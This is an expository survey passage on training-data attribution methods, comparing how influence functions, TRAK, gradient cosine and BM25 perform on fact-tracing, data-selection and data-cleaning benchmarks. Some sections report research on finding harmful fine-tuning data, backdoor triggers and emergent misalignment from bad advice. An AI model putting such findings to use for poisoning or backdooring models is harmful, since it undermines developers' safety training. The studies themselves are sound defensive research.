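The tensor train did best on both tests, but the middle rows show that metrics based on random subsets can be misleading about targeted removals. The datamodel with a few three-way interactions had less than half the linear model's error on random subsets but more than twice its error on the targeted removal. Removing one relation leaves 21 of the 24 groups, and fewer than one random subset in 7,000 is that large. The datamodels almost certainly weren't fitted to any training set like it, so they had to extrapolate, and some did so very badly.

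Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets and a single product-based model explained 67%. On news classification, the gains varied with the number of training runs. They compared only datamodels fitted to retrained models, so the experiments don't show how well influence functions or TRAK would have done. Those methods could in principle pick up interactions if someone recomputed the scores after each change to the training data, but LDS normally tests one fixed list of scores.

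## Why do similarity scores do well at cleaning and choosing data?

A method scores well on LDS by estimating thousands of small effects accurately. Data-cleaning tests require much less, because a method only has to rank a known group of bad examples above everything else, whether or not each one changed the model. These examples usually resemble one another, which gives similarity scores an advantage.

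Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are toxic, but 20 of them cause nearly all of a model's toxic replies. A method that ranks all 100 first, in any order, has a perfect AUPRC of 1. A method that ranks those 20 first and scatters the other 80 at random has an AUPRC of only about 0.21. Yet removing the second method's top 20 would prevent most of the toxic replies, while the first method's top 20 would include, on average, only four of the conversations that cause them.

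### Resemblance as the goal

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested for resemblance on purpose, because they wanted to justify a model's prediction by showing the user a similar training example. A user who is shown a dog as the reason for the answer "cat" may stop trusting the model, even if the answer is right. In their identical class test, a method therefore passes for a given query if its top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted.

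On average, gradient cosine passed on 99.6% of queries, cosine similarity between last-layer hidden states on 88.8%, Grad-Dot on 70.1% and influence functions on 37.2%. A harder test merged the classes at random into two and required the top example to come from the query's original class. The methods ranked in the same order, with pass rates of 75.3%, 63.6%, 40.3% and 30.9%. These tests measure whether an explanation looks plausible, not whether the model would have predicted something else without training on the example.

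Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used a similar test to judge influence itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, took harmful replies as queries, and assumed that the harmful training examples were the most influential. When these made up half the data, every method ranked one of them first for more than 90% of queries. When they made up 8%, representation similarity still did so for 97.7% of queries, but the best influence-function method did so for only 7.3%. Representation similarity also did best when the right answers were examples of the same type of task or with the same backdoor trigger (a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour).

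The harmful examples matter as a group. Fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 0.24% to about 90%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. But 20 examples that all train the model to comply may be as redundant as documents A and A′, so removing any one of them might change nothing.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest in the task-type data. The examples ranked highest by representation similarity produced better models on two of the three datasets. This is evidence that those examples were useful for teaching the task, but it is weaker evidence about influence, because a small training set needs examples of every type, and a method that finds the right type for each query will supply them.

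### Toxic conversations and safe refusals

Jiao and colleagues set a harder detection task in *DATE-LM*, where bad examples made up less than 1% of the data. They added 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench to 10,000 ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned three open language models on each mixture and used 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as queries.

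The table shows the AUPRC averaged over the three datasets. The last row is for Wildguard, a language model built to classify requests and replies as harmful or safe. Wildguard doesn't use the model under study, so its scores are the same for both models.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
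| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | too expensive | too expensive |
| Grad-Dot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

A random ranking would score about 0.01, so all of these methods do better than chance. On the smaller Llama, though, representation similarity leads on average only because of ToxicChat, where it scores 0.632 and LESS scores 0.294. The two tie at 0.792 on XSTest-response, and on JailbreakBench every gradient method has a perfect score while representation similarity has 0.854. On the third model, Pythia-1B, LESS leads on average, with 0.704 against 0.672.

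For the columns with refusals, Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 121 conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant declines. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer. They look much like the unsafe conversations but train the model to do the opposite, and every attribution method ranked many of them as unsafe. On JailbreakBench, EK-FAC's score fell from 1.000 to 0.369 on the smaller Llama, while Wildguard's hardly changed.

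This mistake is unsurprising for representation similarity. Gradient scores should do better, because an example that teaches refusal should have a negative score for a query in which the assistant complies. Their large drop suggests that they also depend mainly on topic and style here.

The choice of query had an even larger effect. The queries behind the table's scores pair a prompt with an unsafe reply from the dataset. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe replies written by the fine-tuned Pythia-1B, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench. The other gradient methods also fell to chance level on both datasets.

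Jiao and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy gradients and recommend using the dataset's replies, which also gives every method the same targets. But the original purpose of attribution is to explain a model's own output. The good scores come from the easier task of finding training data that resemble known bad examples.

### Does the best detector remove the most harmful examples?

If all unsafe examples did equal damage, the best detector would also be the best guide to what to remove. Jiao and colleagues tested this by removing the 30 conversations each method ranked highest and fine-tuning again, without the added refusals. Another language model, GPT-4o, then graded the new model's replies to unsafe prompts. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of replies that got the worst possible grade. The first column of numbers is for models trained on all of the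 unsafe examples, and the last is for models trained on none of them.

| Model and dataset | All unsafe data | Without Wildguard's top 30 | Without representation similarity's top 30 | Without LESS's top 30 | No unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest-response | 74.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
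| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 17.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest-response | 68.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 27.3 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest-response | 86.0 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 58.7 | 74.0 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

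Removing LESS's top 30 examples gives a lower attack success rate than removing Wildguard's in all nine cases, even though Wildguard was the better detector in seven of them. (LESS detected slightly better on JailbreakBench for the two smaller models.) Representation similarity shows a similar reversal on the largest model. It detects almost perfectly on JailbreakBench (AUPRC 0.980), so nearly all of its top 30 must be unsafe. Yet removing them left an attack success rate of 74.0%, compared with 55.3% for LESS.

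The individual numbers are noisy. On Pythia-1B, removing 30 conversations from the JailbreakBench mixture made the model less safe whichever of these methods chose them. In four cases, the model without LESS's top 30 was safer than a model that had never seen the unsafe data. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of replies, but that doesn't remove the variation between training runs. They also didn't try removing 30 random conversations. Still, if LESS and Wildguard were equally good, the chance of LESS winning all nine comparisons would be only about 1 in 512.

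LESS also had an advantage unrelated to measuring influence. It ranked the training data by similarity to specific unsafe queries, whereas Wildguard applied a general idea of harm. The safety test probably used the same prompts that LESS had been given as queries. The attack success rates on XSTest-response are all multiples of 2%, and the others all fit multiples of 1/150, as they would with five replies to each of the 10 or 30 query prompts. LESS may therefore have simply removed the conversations closest to the test. However, representation similarity used the same queries and did worse than LESS in every case.

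Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested more directly whether bad examples do equal damage. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Every example was bad, so a good-or-bad label couldn't help choose among them. They then removed a fifth of the data in various ways, with 12 training runs for each.

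| Removed fifth of the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential according to EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential according to EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to Wildguard | little change |
| Least harmful according to Wildguard | about 47% |

Removing the less potent bad advice can therefore make a model worse, because the remaining examples are more potent on average. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the data by influence and trained models on separate tenths of it. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points below it. Wildguard's scores put the tenths in a similar order but usually with smaller differences between them, so harmfulness carries some information about influence.

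In another experiment, half of the advice was good and half was bad. Wildguard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing Wildguard's top fifth, which contained more bad advice. The difference was small, but it was measured over repeated training runs and is the same reversal as in *DATE-LM*.

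EK-FAC's success here also shows that a model's own replies can work as queries, even though Pythia-1B's did not. Paulo and colleagues took ten of their model's answers to each question and weighted each answer by how much better or worse than average it was. Aligned and misaligned answers then counted in opposite directions, which cancelled whatever they had in common, such as being written in English or offering advice. Influence estimated from half of the evaluation questions worked about as well on the full set, so the result doesn't depend on using every test question as a query.

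Influence also depended on the model. Scores from the model being trained were generally the best for choosing which data to remove, and two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated. A label such as "harmful" is the same for every model, which limits how well fixed labels can approximate influence.

### Why cosine beats the dot product

In the detection tests, gradient cosine usually beats Grad-Dot by a wide margin, probably because it cancels the effect of very large gradients. For a fixed query, the dot product ranks training examples by

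$$\|\nabla L(z_i)\|\cos\big(\nabla L(q),\nabla L(z_i)\big)$$

A relevant example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. An almost irrelevant one with a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.0 and ranks higher.

Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Grad-Dot and influence functions repeatedly picked the same very few training images, which had extremely large gradients, for queries of every class. A version of influence functions that divides by the lengths of the curvature-corrected gradients passed the identical class test on 77.9% of queries, compared with 37.2% for ordinary influence functions. The low score of ordinary influence functions was therefore largely due to gradient scale rather than the curvature correction.

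Chang and colleagues measured the effect on text by adding TrackStar's corrections one at a time and searching the Wikipedia sentences with each version.

| Version | MRR | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| Cosine | 0.266 | +0.65 |
| Cosine with a curvature matrix | 0.290 | +0.85 |
| Cosine with the optimiser's rescaling | 0.300 | +0.71 |
| Cosine with both | 0.295 | +0.87 |
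| TrackStar, with curvature estimated partly from the queries | 0.365 | +0.90 |

Dividing by the lengths quadrupled the MRR and nearly doubled the tail-patch score. The effect was even larger on the full web corpus, where passages are longer. Switching from dot product to cosine there, with the optimiser's rescaling in both versions, raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 and the tail-patch score from +0.04 to +1.95.

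The higher MRR is easy to explain, since a huge gradient doesn't mean a passage contains the fact. The higher tail-patch score is more surprising, because a passage with a larger gradient should change the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude that the normalisation mainly removes noise.

Random projection is one likely source of this noise. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers gives the cosine a random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}\approx0.004$. This error is harmless for most passages, but the dot product multiplies it by the gradient's length, so among millions of passages, some with very large gradients will score highly by chance.

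Normalisation also complicates the comparison between similarity scores and second-order methods in *DATE-LM*. Representation similarity, gradient cosine and LESS all use cosines, while EK-FAC and Grad-Dot don't. EK-FAC detects unsafe data better than Grad-Dot on both small models when there are no refusals, so curvature seems to help a little. *DATE-LM* didn't test a cosine version of EK-FAC, which would have separated the effect of curvature from that of normalisation.

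The second-order methods in Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments had the same problem and may have corrected very little for curvature. The paper shows that when the Hessian's rank is much lower than its dimension, even a little damping produces nearly the same ranking as Grad-Dot. One of the second-order methods, LiSSA, scored within a percentage point of Grad-Dot in many of the tests. The results are therefore poor evidence against curvature corrections that work as intended.

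### Choosing training data

Methods that need little computation also do well at choosing data. Jiao and colleagues had each method pick 100,000 of a million web documents, using passages from a reading test as queries, then briefly continued training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on the selection. The average score on seven other tests was 49.83% with random documents, 50.26% with either BM25 or gradient cosine, and 50.63% with a classifier that rates a document's educational value. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the average by at most about 0.1 points. Gradient cosine took about ten times as much computation as BM25 to reach the same score.

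Selecting documents by their measured effects gave an average of 50.36%, no better than the classifier. The effect of each document was measured as the change in loss on the queries after one training step on it, and the documents that lowered that loss most were chosen. Better estimates of influence therefore wouldn't have closed the gap, because a document can help a model predict these particular passages without making it better at the seven tests.

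The fine-tuning results were similar but noisier. Each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for a particular test of knowledge, mathematics or reasoning. RDS+, the representation-similarity variant, scored 62.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 60.2% for random selection and 58.4% for gradient cosine. On the mathematics test, RDS+ only matched the average for random selection. Three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on the knowledge test, so most gaps between methods mean little.

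How the scores are used also matters. In the web-document experiment, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to every method's scores to make the selection more varied, and the wrong amount of noise could make an attribution method perform worse than random selection.

### Wrong labels

Similarity scores that ignore labels can't identify wrong labels, so representation similarity barely beat a random ranking in Li and colleagues' 2026 test on mislabelled images.

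Gradient cosine does use the labels. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it splits into two factors,

$$\cos\big(\nabla L(q),\nabla L(z_i)\big)=\cos(r_q,r_i)\,\cos(x_q,x_i)$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the list of prediction errors, one for each class. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. Given a correctly labelled cat as the query, a similar cat labelled "dog" therefore has a strongly negative score.

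Even so, gradient cosine fails in the usual test for wrong labels, because each example is its own query and always scores 1. Grad-Dot gives example $z_i$ the score $\|\nabla L(z_i)\|^2$, the squared length of its gradient. The length identifies wrong labels. In two-class logistic regression, it is proportional to $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If $p_i$ is 0.98 for a correctly labelled image and 0.10 for a mislabelled one of similar size, the squared lengths differ by a factor of $(0.90/0.02)^2$, or about 2,000. Large gradients therefore help find wrong labels, although they can dominate the results of a search for toxic text or stated facts.

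Deng and colleagues used the *dattri* library to score the same methods on leave-one-out correlation, LDS and detection of wrong labels, and summarized the results in three grades. The next table shows the grades for neural networks. Representer points, a family that the other comparisons here don't include, combine similarity in the last hidden layer with the gradient of the training loss. Conjugate gradients and Arnoldi are two ways to approximate the inverse Hessian.

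| Method | Leave-one-out | LDS | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | random | much better than random | much better than random |
| Influence functions, conjugate gradients | random | better than random | better than random |
| Influence functions, Arnoldi | random | random | better than random |
| TracIn and Grad-Dot | random | better than random | better than random |
| Gradient cosine | random | better than random | random |
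| Representer points | random | random | better than random |

The rankings differ within one benchmark. Gradient cosine predicts how retrained models behave better than representer points or the Arnoldi version of influence functions, but both of those find wrong labels and gradient cosine doesn't. The order doesn't completely reverse, because TRAK has the top grade on both LDS and finding wrong labels. For logistic regression, all methods beat chance on leave-one-out correlation and LDS, but gradient cosine again fails to find wrong labels.

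These grades are coarse and combine several networks. Only TRAK did better than chance on the hardest label test, which used a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 images. A network that large can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. It then gives a mislabelled image's label a probability close to 1, and that image's gradient becomes as small as the other images' gradients. That may be why Grad-Dot failed there, though Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

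## How much of the disagreement comes from benchmark design?

BM25 beats gradient methods on some fact-tracing benchmarks and loses to them on others, even under the same metric. The benchmarks differ in their documents, queries and which documents count as correct, so some of the disagreement must come from their design. In *DATE-LM*, gradient methods overtook BM25 when Jiao and colleagues replaced true answers in the training data with false ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from invented facts. BM25 led on both of its tasks. Gradient methods caught up on one of them after the researchers changed how these methods score a document.

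### False facts in *DATE-LM*

Jiao and colleagues taught models false facts to remove the advantage that shared names give keyword search in FTRACE-TREx. They chose 20 answers from a collection of short factual statements and replaced each with a particular wrong answer in half of its training examples. One of these examples places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. After fine-tuning, the model completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of the collection's answer, "Italy". That false answer becomes a query, and the correct documents are the training examples with the same swap.

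The researchers also tested the methods on FTRACE-TREx itself, using 285 facts with ten supporting examples each. The table gives the MRR on both datasets.

| Method | Pythia-1B, FTRACE-TREx | Pythia-1B, swapped | Llama-3.1-8B, FTRACE-TREx | Llama-3.1-8B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.826 |
| Representation similarity | 0.231 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.965 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.350 | 0.836 | 0.465 | 0.970 |
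| LESS | 0.273 | 0.772 | 0.010 | 0.991 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.111 | 0.768 | 0.010 | 0.303 |

Keyword search still worked after the swaps. BM25's MRR rose on Pythia-1B and fell only slightly on Llama-3.1-8B. As with the invented entities in FTRACE-Synth, the methods' ranking changed mainly because the other methods improved. BM25 probably still does well because the query and the correct examples share the swapped answer, "Canada", though they no longer share a subject, since no training example mentions Ferrero.

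The number of correct documents also changed, from ten supporting examples per fact in the FTRACE-TREx test to an average of about 60 training examples per swap. Having more correct documents makes it easier to get one to the top of the ranking, which is all MRR measures. But the top 50 often can't hold all of them, which may be one reason BM25's Recall@50 on Pythia-1B fell from 0.780 to 0.305. Gradient cosine's Recall@50 rose from 0.226 to 0.493 despite that limit.

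The Pythia-1B results rest on very few queries. The dataset sizes imply about 275 held-out questions, and the model gave the swapped answer to only 9.1% of them, which leaves at most about 25. Moving about three of these from second place to first would close the gap between BM25 and gradient cosine. Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the questions, so its results are more reliable. On that model, representation similarity does almost exactly as well as gradient cosine, so the redesign doesn't clearly favor gradients over similarity.

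### Is the redesign fairer?

In FTRACE-TREx, removing all of the labelled sentences barely affected the model's answers. The swapped data fix this fault, because models that hadn't trained on the swapped examples gave the swapped answers to at most 2.3% of the held-out questions. The examples labelled as correct therefore do cause the behaviour, at least as a group.

But the task is now to find documents that teach the model to replace one answer with another, rather than to find a source. No training example states that Ferrero died in Canada, and nothing in BM25's scoring favors a false statement about cheese over a true statement about Canada. The task may also be easier than usual for gradient methods, because a model that has learned the true answer assigns a low probability to the false one, which produces a large gradient.

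Jiao and colleagues ran removal tests on both datasets, and LESS did better than BM25 on both. On FTRACE-TREx, they removed each method's top ten examples and fine-tuned again. Pythia-1B then answered 36.7% of the questions correctly without LESS's picks and 49.3% without BM25's. The contrast with the labels is greatest on Llama-3.1-8B, where LESS's top 50 contained only 3.6% of the supporting examples and BM25's contained 86.6%. Yet accuracy was lower without LESS's picks (29.3%) than without BM25's (39.3%).

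Llama-3.1-8B still gave the false answer to 27.3% of the queries after BM25's picks were removed from the swapped data, but to only 1.0% after gradient cosine's picks were removed. Neither test includes a run with randomly removed examples, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The better gradient methods thus rank higher under the removal test on both datasets, but under MRR only on the swapped one. As Jiao and colleagues intended, the swap brings the labels closer to what the removal test measures. That makes the benchmark fairer for someone looking for the data that changed a model, but not for someone who wants to check a claim against its source.

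Published rankings can hide this choice. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* rank fact-tracing methods only on the swapped data, by the average of MRR and Recall@50. BM25's three entries, one for each model, rank 16th to 18th out of 19. A reader who saw only that ranking would conclude that keyword search is one of the worst ways to trace a fact.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) kept the task of finding a source but tried to make word overlap less useful. They trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked short questions about them, some in disguised or indirect wording. They also wrote near-copies of the articles that lacked the facts needed for the answers. On two 8-billion-parameter models, MinHash, a word-overlap method, placed a correct article in its top ten for at most 0.1% of questions. The best text embeddings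 did so for 43.1% and 33.3% of plainly worded questions.

MinHash is a poor substitute for BM25, however. It divides the overlap between two texts by everything in either text, so a short question scores almost zero against a long article even if the article contains every word of the question. Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor any gradient method, so we can't yet tell from their results whether their benchmark favours BM25 or gradient methods.

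### Changing one property at a time

Comparing such different benchmarks can't show why a method fails. Yu and colleagues therefore created the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which lets them vary one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented facts.

The first task teaches functions that always return the same value. For instance, f7 always returns v7, and both names are symbols new to the model. Each document explains one function in about 140 words, in a style such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The researchers kept the wording of the query, "The output of f7(67) is", out of these documents. The second task teaches sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the "Birch" queue, and then tests the model on an item it hasn't seen.

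The table shows Recall@N for 50 functions, where N is the number of documents that teach each fact. Recall@N is the share of those documents that appear in the top N. The last column shows recall after adding one distractor for each teaching document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that has the query's wording and the right answer but the wrong function.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
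|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

BM25 does well on CATT because the name f7 appears only in the documents that teach f7. It also scored 1.00 on the sorting rules, each of which has its own vocabulary, while no gradient method scored above 0.32. In *DATE-LM*'s swapped data, by contrast, no training example mentions the subject of the query.

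The comparison across columns isn't perfectly controlled, because Yu and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents. The model therefore saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. TRAK's sharp drop in recall also depends on how much it compresses each gradient. With 50 documents per fact, its recall is 0.07 when it compresses each gradient to the standard 4,000 numbers and 0.51 when it keeps about 127,000.

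Repetition could also lower recall legitimately, because 50 documents that teach the same fact may be as redundant as documents A and A′. But redundancy can't be the main reason for the low scores here, since a simple change to Grad-Dot makes it find nearly all 50.

### How averaging hides the relevant tokens

A document's training loss is an average over its tokens, so its gradient score is also an average of token scores. Most of those tokens are unrelated to the query, so the few from which the model learns the fact have little effect on the document's score, a problem Yu and colleagues call dilution.

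Suppose a document has 240 tokens, and the ten that teach the fact each have a score of 3. The other scores vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The document's total is about 30, while the totals of documents that don't teach the fact vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 15. In a set of 2,450 such documents, about 65 would score above 30 by chance. If each document's score is instead the average of its ten highest token scores, the relevant document gets about 3 and the others about 2.1, with so little variation that almost none would rank above it.

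Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, makes the problem worse. If $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss is $L=-\log p_y$. As in the comparison of TRAK with influence functions, this equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, so its gradient contains the factor $1-p_y$:

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla f,\qquad f=\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$$

As the model becomes certain of a token, $1-p_y$ goes to zero and the token's gradient vanishes. A token with a probability of 0.5 thus gets 50 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.99, even if both matter equally to the query. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the logits doesn't vanish, because its length is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$, as Yu and colleagues prove.

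This is especially harmful in fact tracing, because the tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model has learned best. In one document about a sorting rule, item names had the highest cross-entropy scores, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. When Yu and colleagues used the gradient of the log-odds $f$ instead, the words for the correct queue had the highest scores, and the document rose to 12th.

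### Two changes to the score

For the repair, Yu and colleagues compute each training token's gradient from the log-odds, which removes the factor $1-p_y$, and average only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table shows Grad-Dot's recall with 50 documents per fact in one training run.

| Scoring | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
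| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Across all settings, the two changes together raised the recall of six gradient methods by 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (Grad-Dot) percentage points. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, the repaired versions of Grad-Dot and EK-FAC overtook BM25, although the documents and labels were the same. On the sorting rules, BM25 kept a large lead over the best gradient method, EK-FAC, which averaged 0.55 after the repair.

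Standard TRAK isn't one of the six. It already uses log-odds gradients, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which reintroduces the confidence factor. Dropping this weight left TRAK's recall at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact and no distractors, so its narrow projection remains a problem.

The distractors distorted the rankings so much partly because they are short. They have about 12 tokens and a teaching document has about 240, so each distractor token counts about 20 times as much in an average. With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised Grad-Dot's mean recall from 0.05 to 0.85. TRAK's weight also favoured the distractors. The model had almost memorised the teaching documents, so their weights were below 0.01, while the distractors' weights were 0.17 to 0.20. Any method that uses this weight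 will rank distractors near the top, however good its gradients are.

### The same repair on a removal test

A repair that helped only on an invented benchmark might be specific to that benchmark, so Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test that Park and colleagues had run on FTRACE-TREx. They chose 50 facts that the small mT5 model had learned in fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 training examples it picked and fine-tuned again. They removed that many because 11,522 examples were labelled as stating one of the facts.

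The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with models retrained on all the data. The last column shows how many of the labelled examples each selection contained, averaged over the facts.

| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relation | Share of labelled examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 4.2 | 13% |
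| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 11.7 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 | 10.9 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 15.3 | 27% |
| Grad-Dot, original | 7 | 3.1 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 22 | 8.4 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 76% |
| All labelled examples | 9 | 1.1 | 100% |

With log-odds gradients, all three methods found more of the labelled examples, and removing the documents they selected caused a larger drop in performance. Some of the earlier disagreement between gradient methods and keyword search therefore came from a weakness in how the gradient methods scored documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens increased the performance drop slightly further, from 44 to 46 points for EK-FAC and from 22 to 23 for Grad-Dot.

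The two metrics still conflicted after the repair. BM25 still found far more of the labelled examples than any gradient method, but removing the examples it selected lowered accuracy less than removing those selected by the repaired methods. Even removing every labelled example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Errors in the gradient scores can't explain this small drop, because those scores weren't used to choose which examples to remove.

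The third column of the table also shows that TRAK's picks teach particular facts and not only a general type of answer, which was in doubt earlier. With log-odds gradients, removing TRAK's picks lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation by 11.7 points, a little under a third of the drop on the 50 facts. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most 4 points. Some of the effect is therefore general, but most is specific to the chosen facts.

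### Why TRAK scored 8 points instead of 34

Park and colleagues reported a 34% drop in accuracy for TRAK and 10% for BM25. In Yu and colleagues' version of the test, the drop was 8 points for the original TRAK and 15 for BM25, although the BM25 figure comes from only three retrained models and has a standard error of 5 points. The ranking of two methods can therefore reverse when researchers run the same test differently.

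Yu and colleagues list four differences from the earlier experiment:

- They computed TRAK's scores on one model instead of averaging over ten.
- They left formatting symbols out of the loss.
- They removed the same number of examples for every method, which meant 11,522 for TRAK instead of 17,914.
- They measured the drop from models retrained on the full data, not from the original model's accuracy.

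They didn't test each difference separately, but their figures suggest that the last one explains about half of the gap. Park and colleagues measured drops from 100%, the original model's accuracy on their 50 facts. When Yu and colleagues retrained their own model on the full data with new random seeds, it answered only 86% of its 50 facts correctly. Measured from 100%, the drop they found for TRAK would have been about 22 points. Their model lost 14 points with nothing removed, which is more than Park and colleagues' drops for BM25 and the labelled examples. This strengthens the suspicion that those two drops were ordinary variation between runs.

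The number of removed examples probably explains little of the rest, because the original TRAK's drop was 9 points after 2,000 removals, 10 after 5,000 and 8 after 11,522. Using a single model is a more likely cause. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 for TRAK with one model and 0.516 with 100.

### A possible cost on a third metric

Log-odds gradients may not help with every metric. They raised recall and the removal-test drop in Yu and colleagues' language models. But when Park and colleagues earlier made the same change, removing the confidence weight from TRAK on the two-class image task, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.391. Their image classifiers are very different from Yu and colleagues' language models, though, and nobody has measured all three metrics on one model.

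The factor $1-p$ in the influence formula may explain this. It belongs in an estimate of the effect of slightly reweighting one example, because an example that the model already predicts with confidence has little further effect on the parameters. But the model may be confident about that example only because it learned the same thing from many others. If they are all removed together, the confidence disappears, so a score that includes the factor underestimates the group's contribution.

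## How much of the disagreement is estimation error?

Rankings can disagree because the metrics measure different things, because the methods' estimates are poor, or because the reference is noisy. The reference is noisy because retrained models vary by chance, sometimes by more than the effect under study. Better estimators can fix only the poor estimates. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes to a published ranking of methods, but experiments that isolate the sources suggest that estimation error explains much of the gap between methods with the same target and less of the conflict between metrics.

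### Exact rankings that still differ

Li and colleagues tested a case with almost no estimation error. They trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty gives the model a single best solution, so they could compute its response to a change in the data almost exactly. They define influence by a behaviour measure, an intervention and a training process. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries, then changed one of these three choices at a time.

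The table compares the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and margin over the strongest rival | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
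| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

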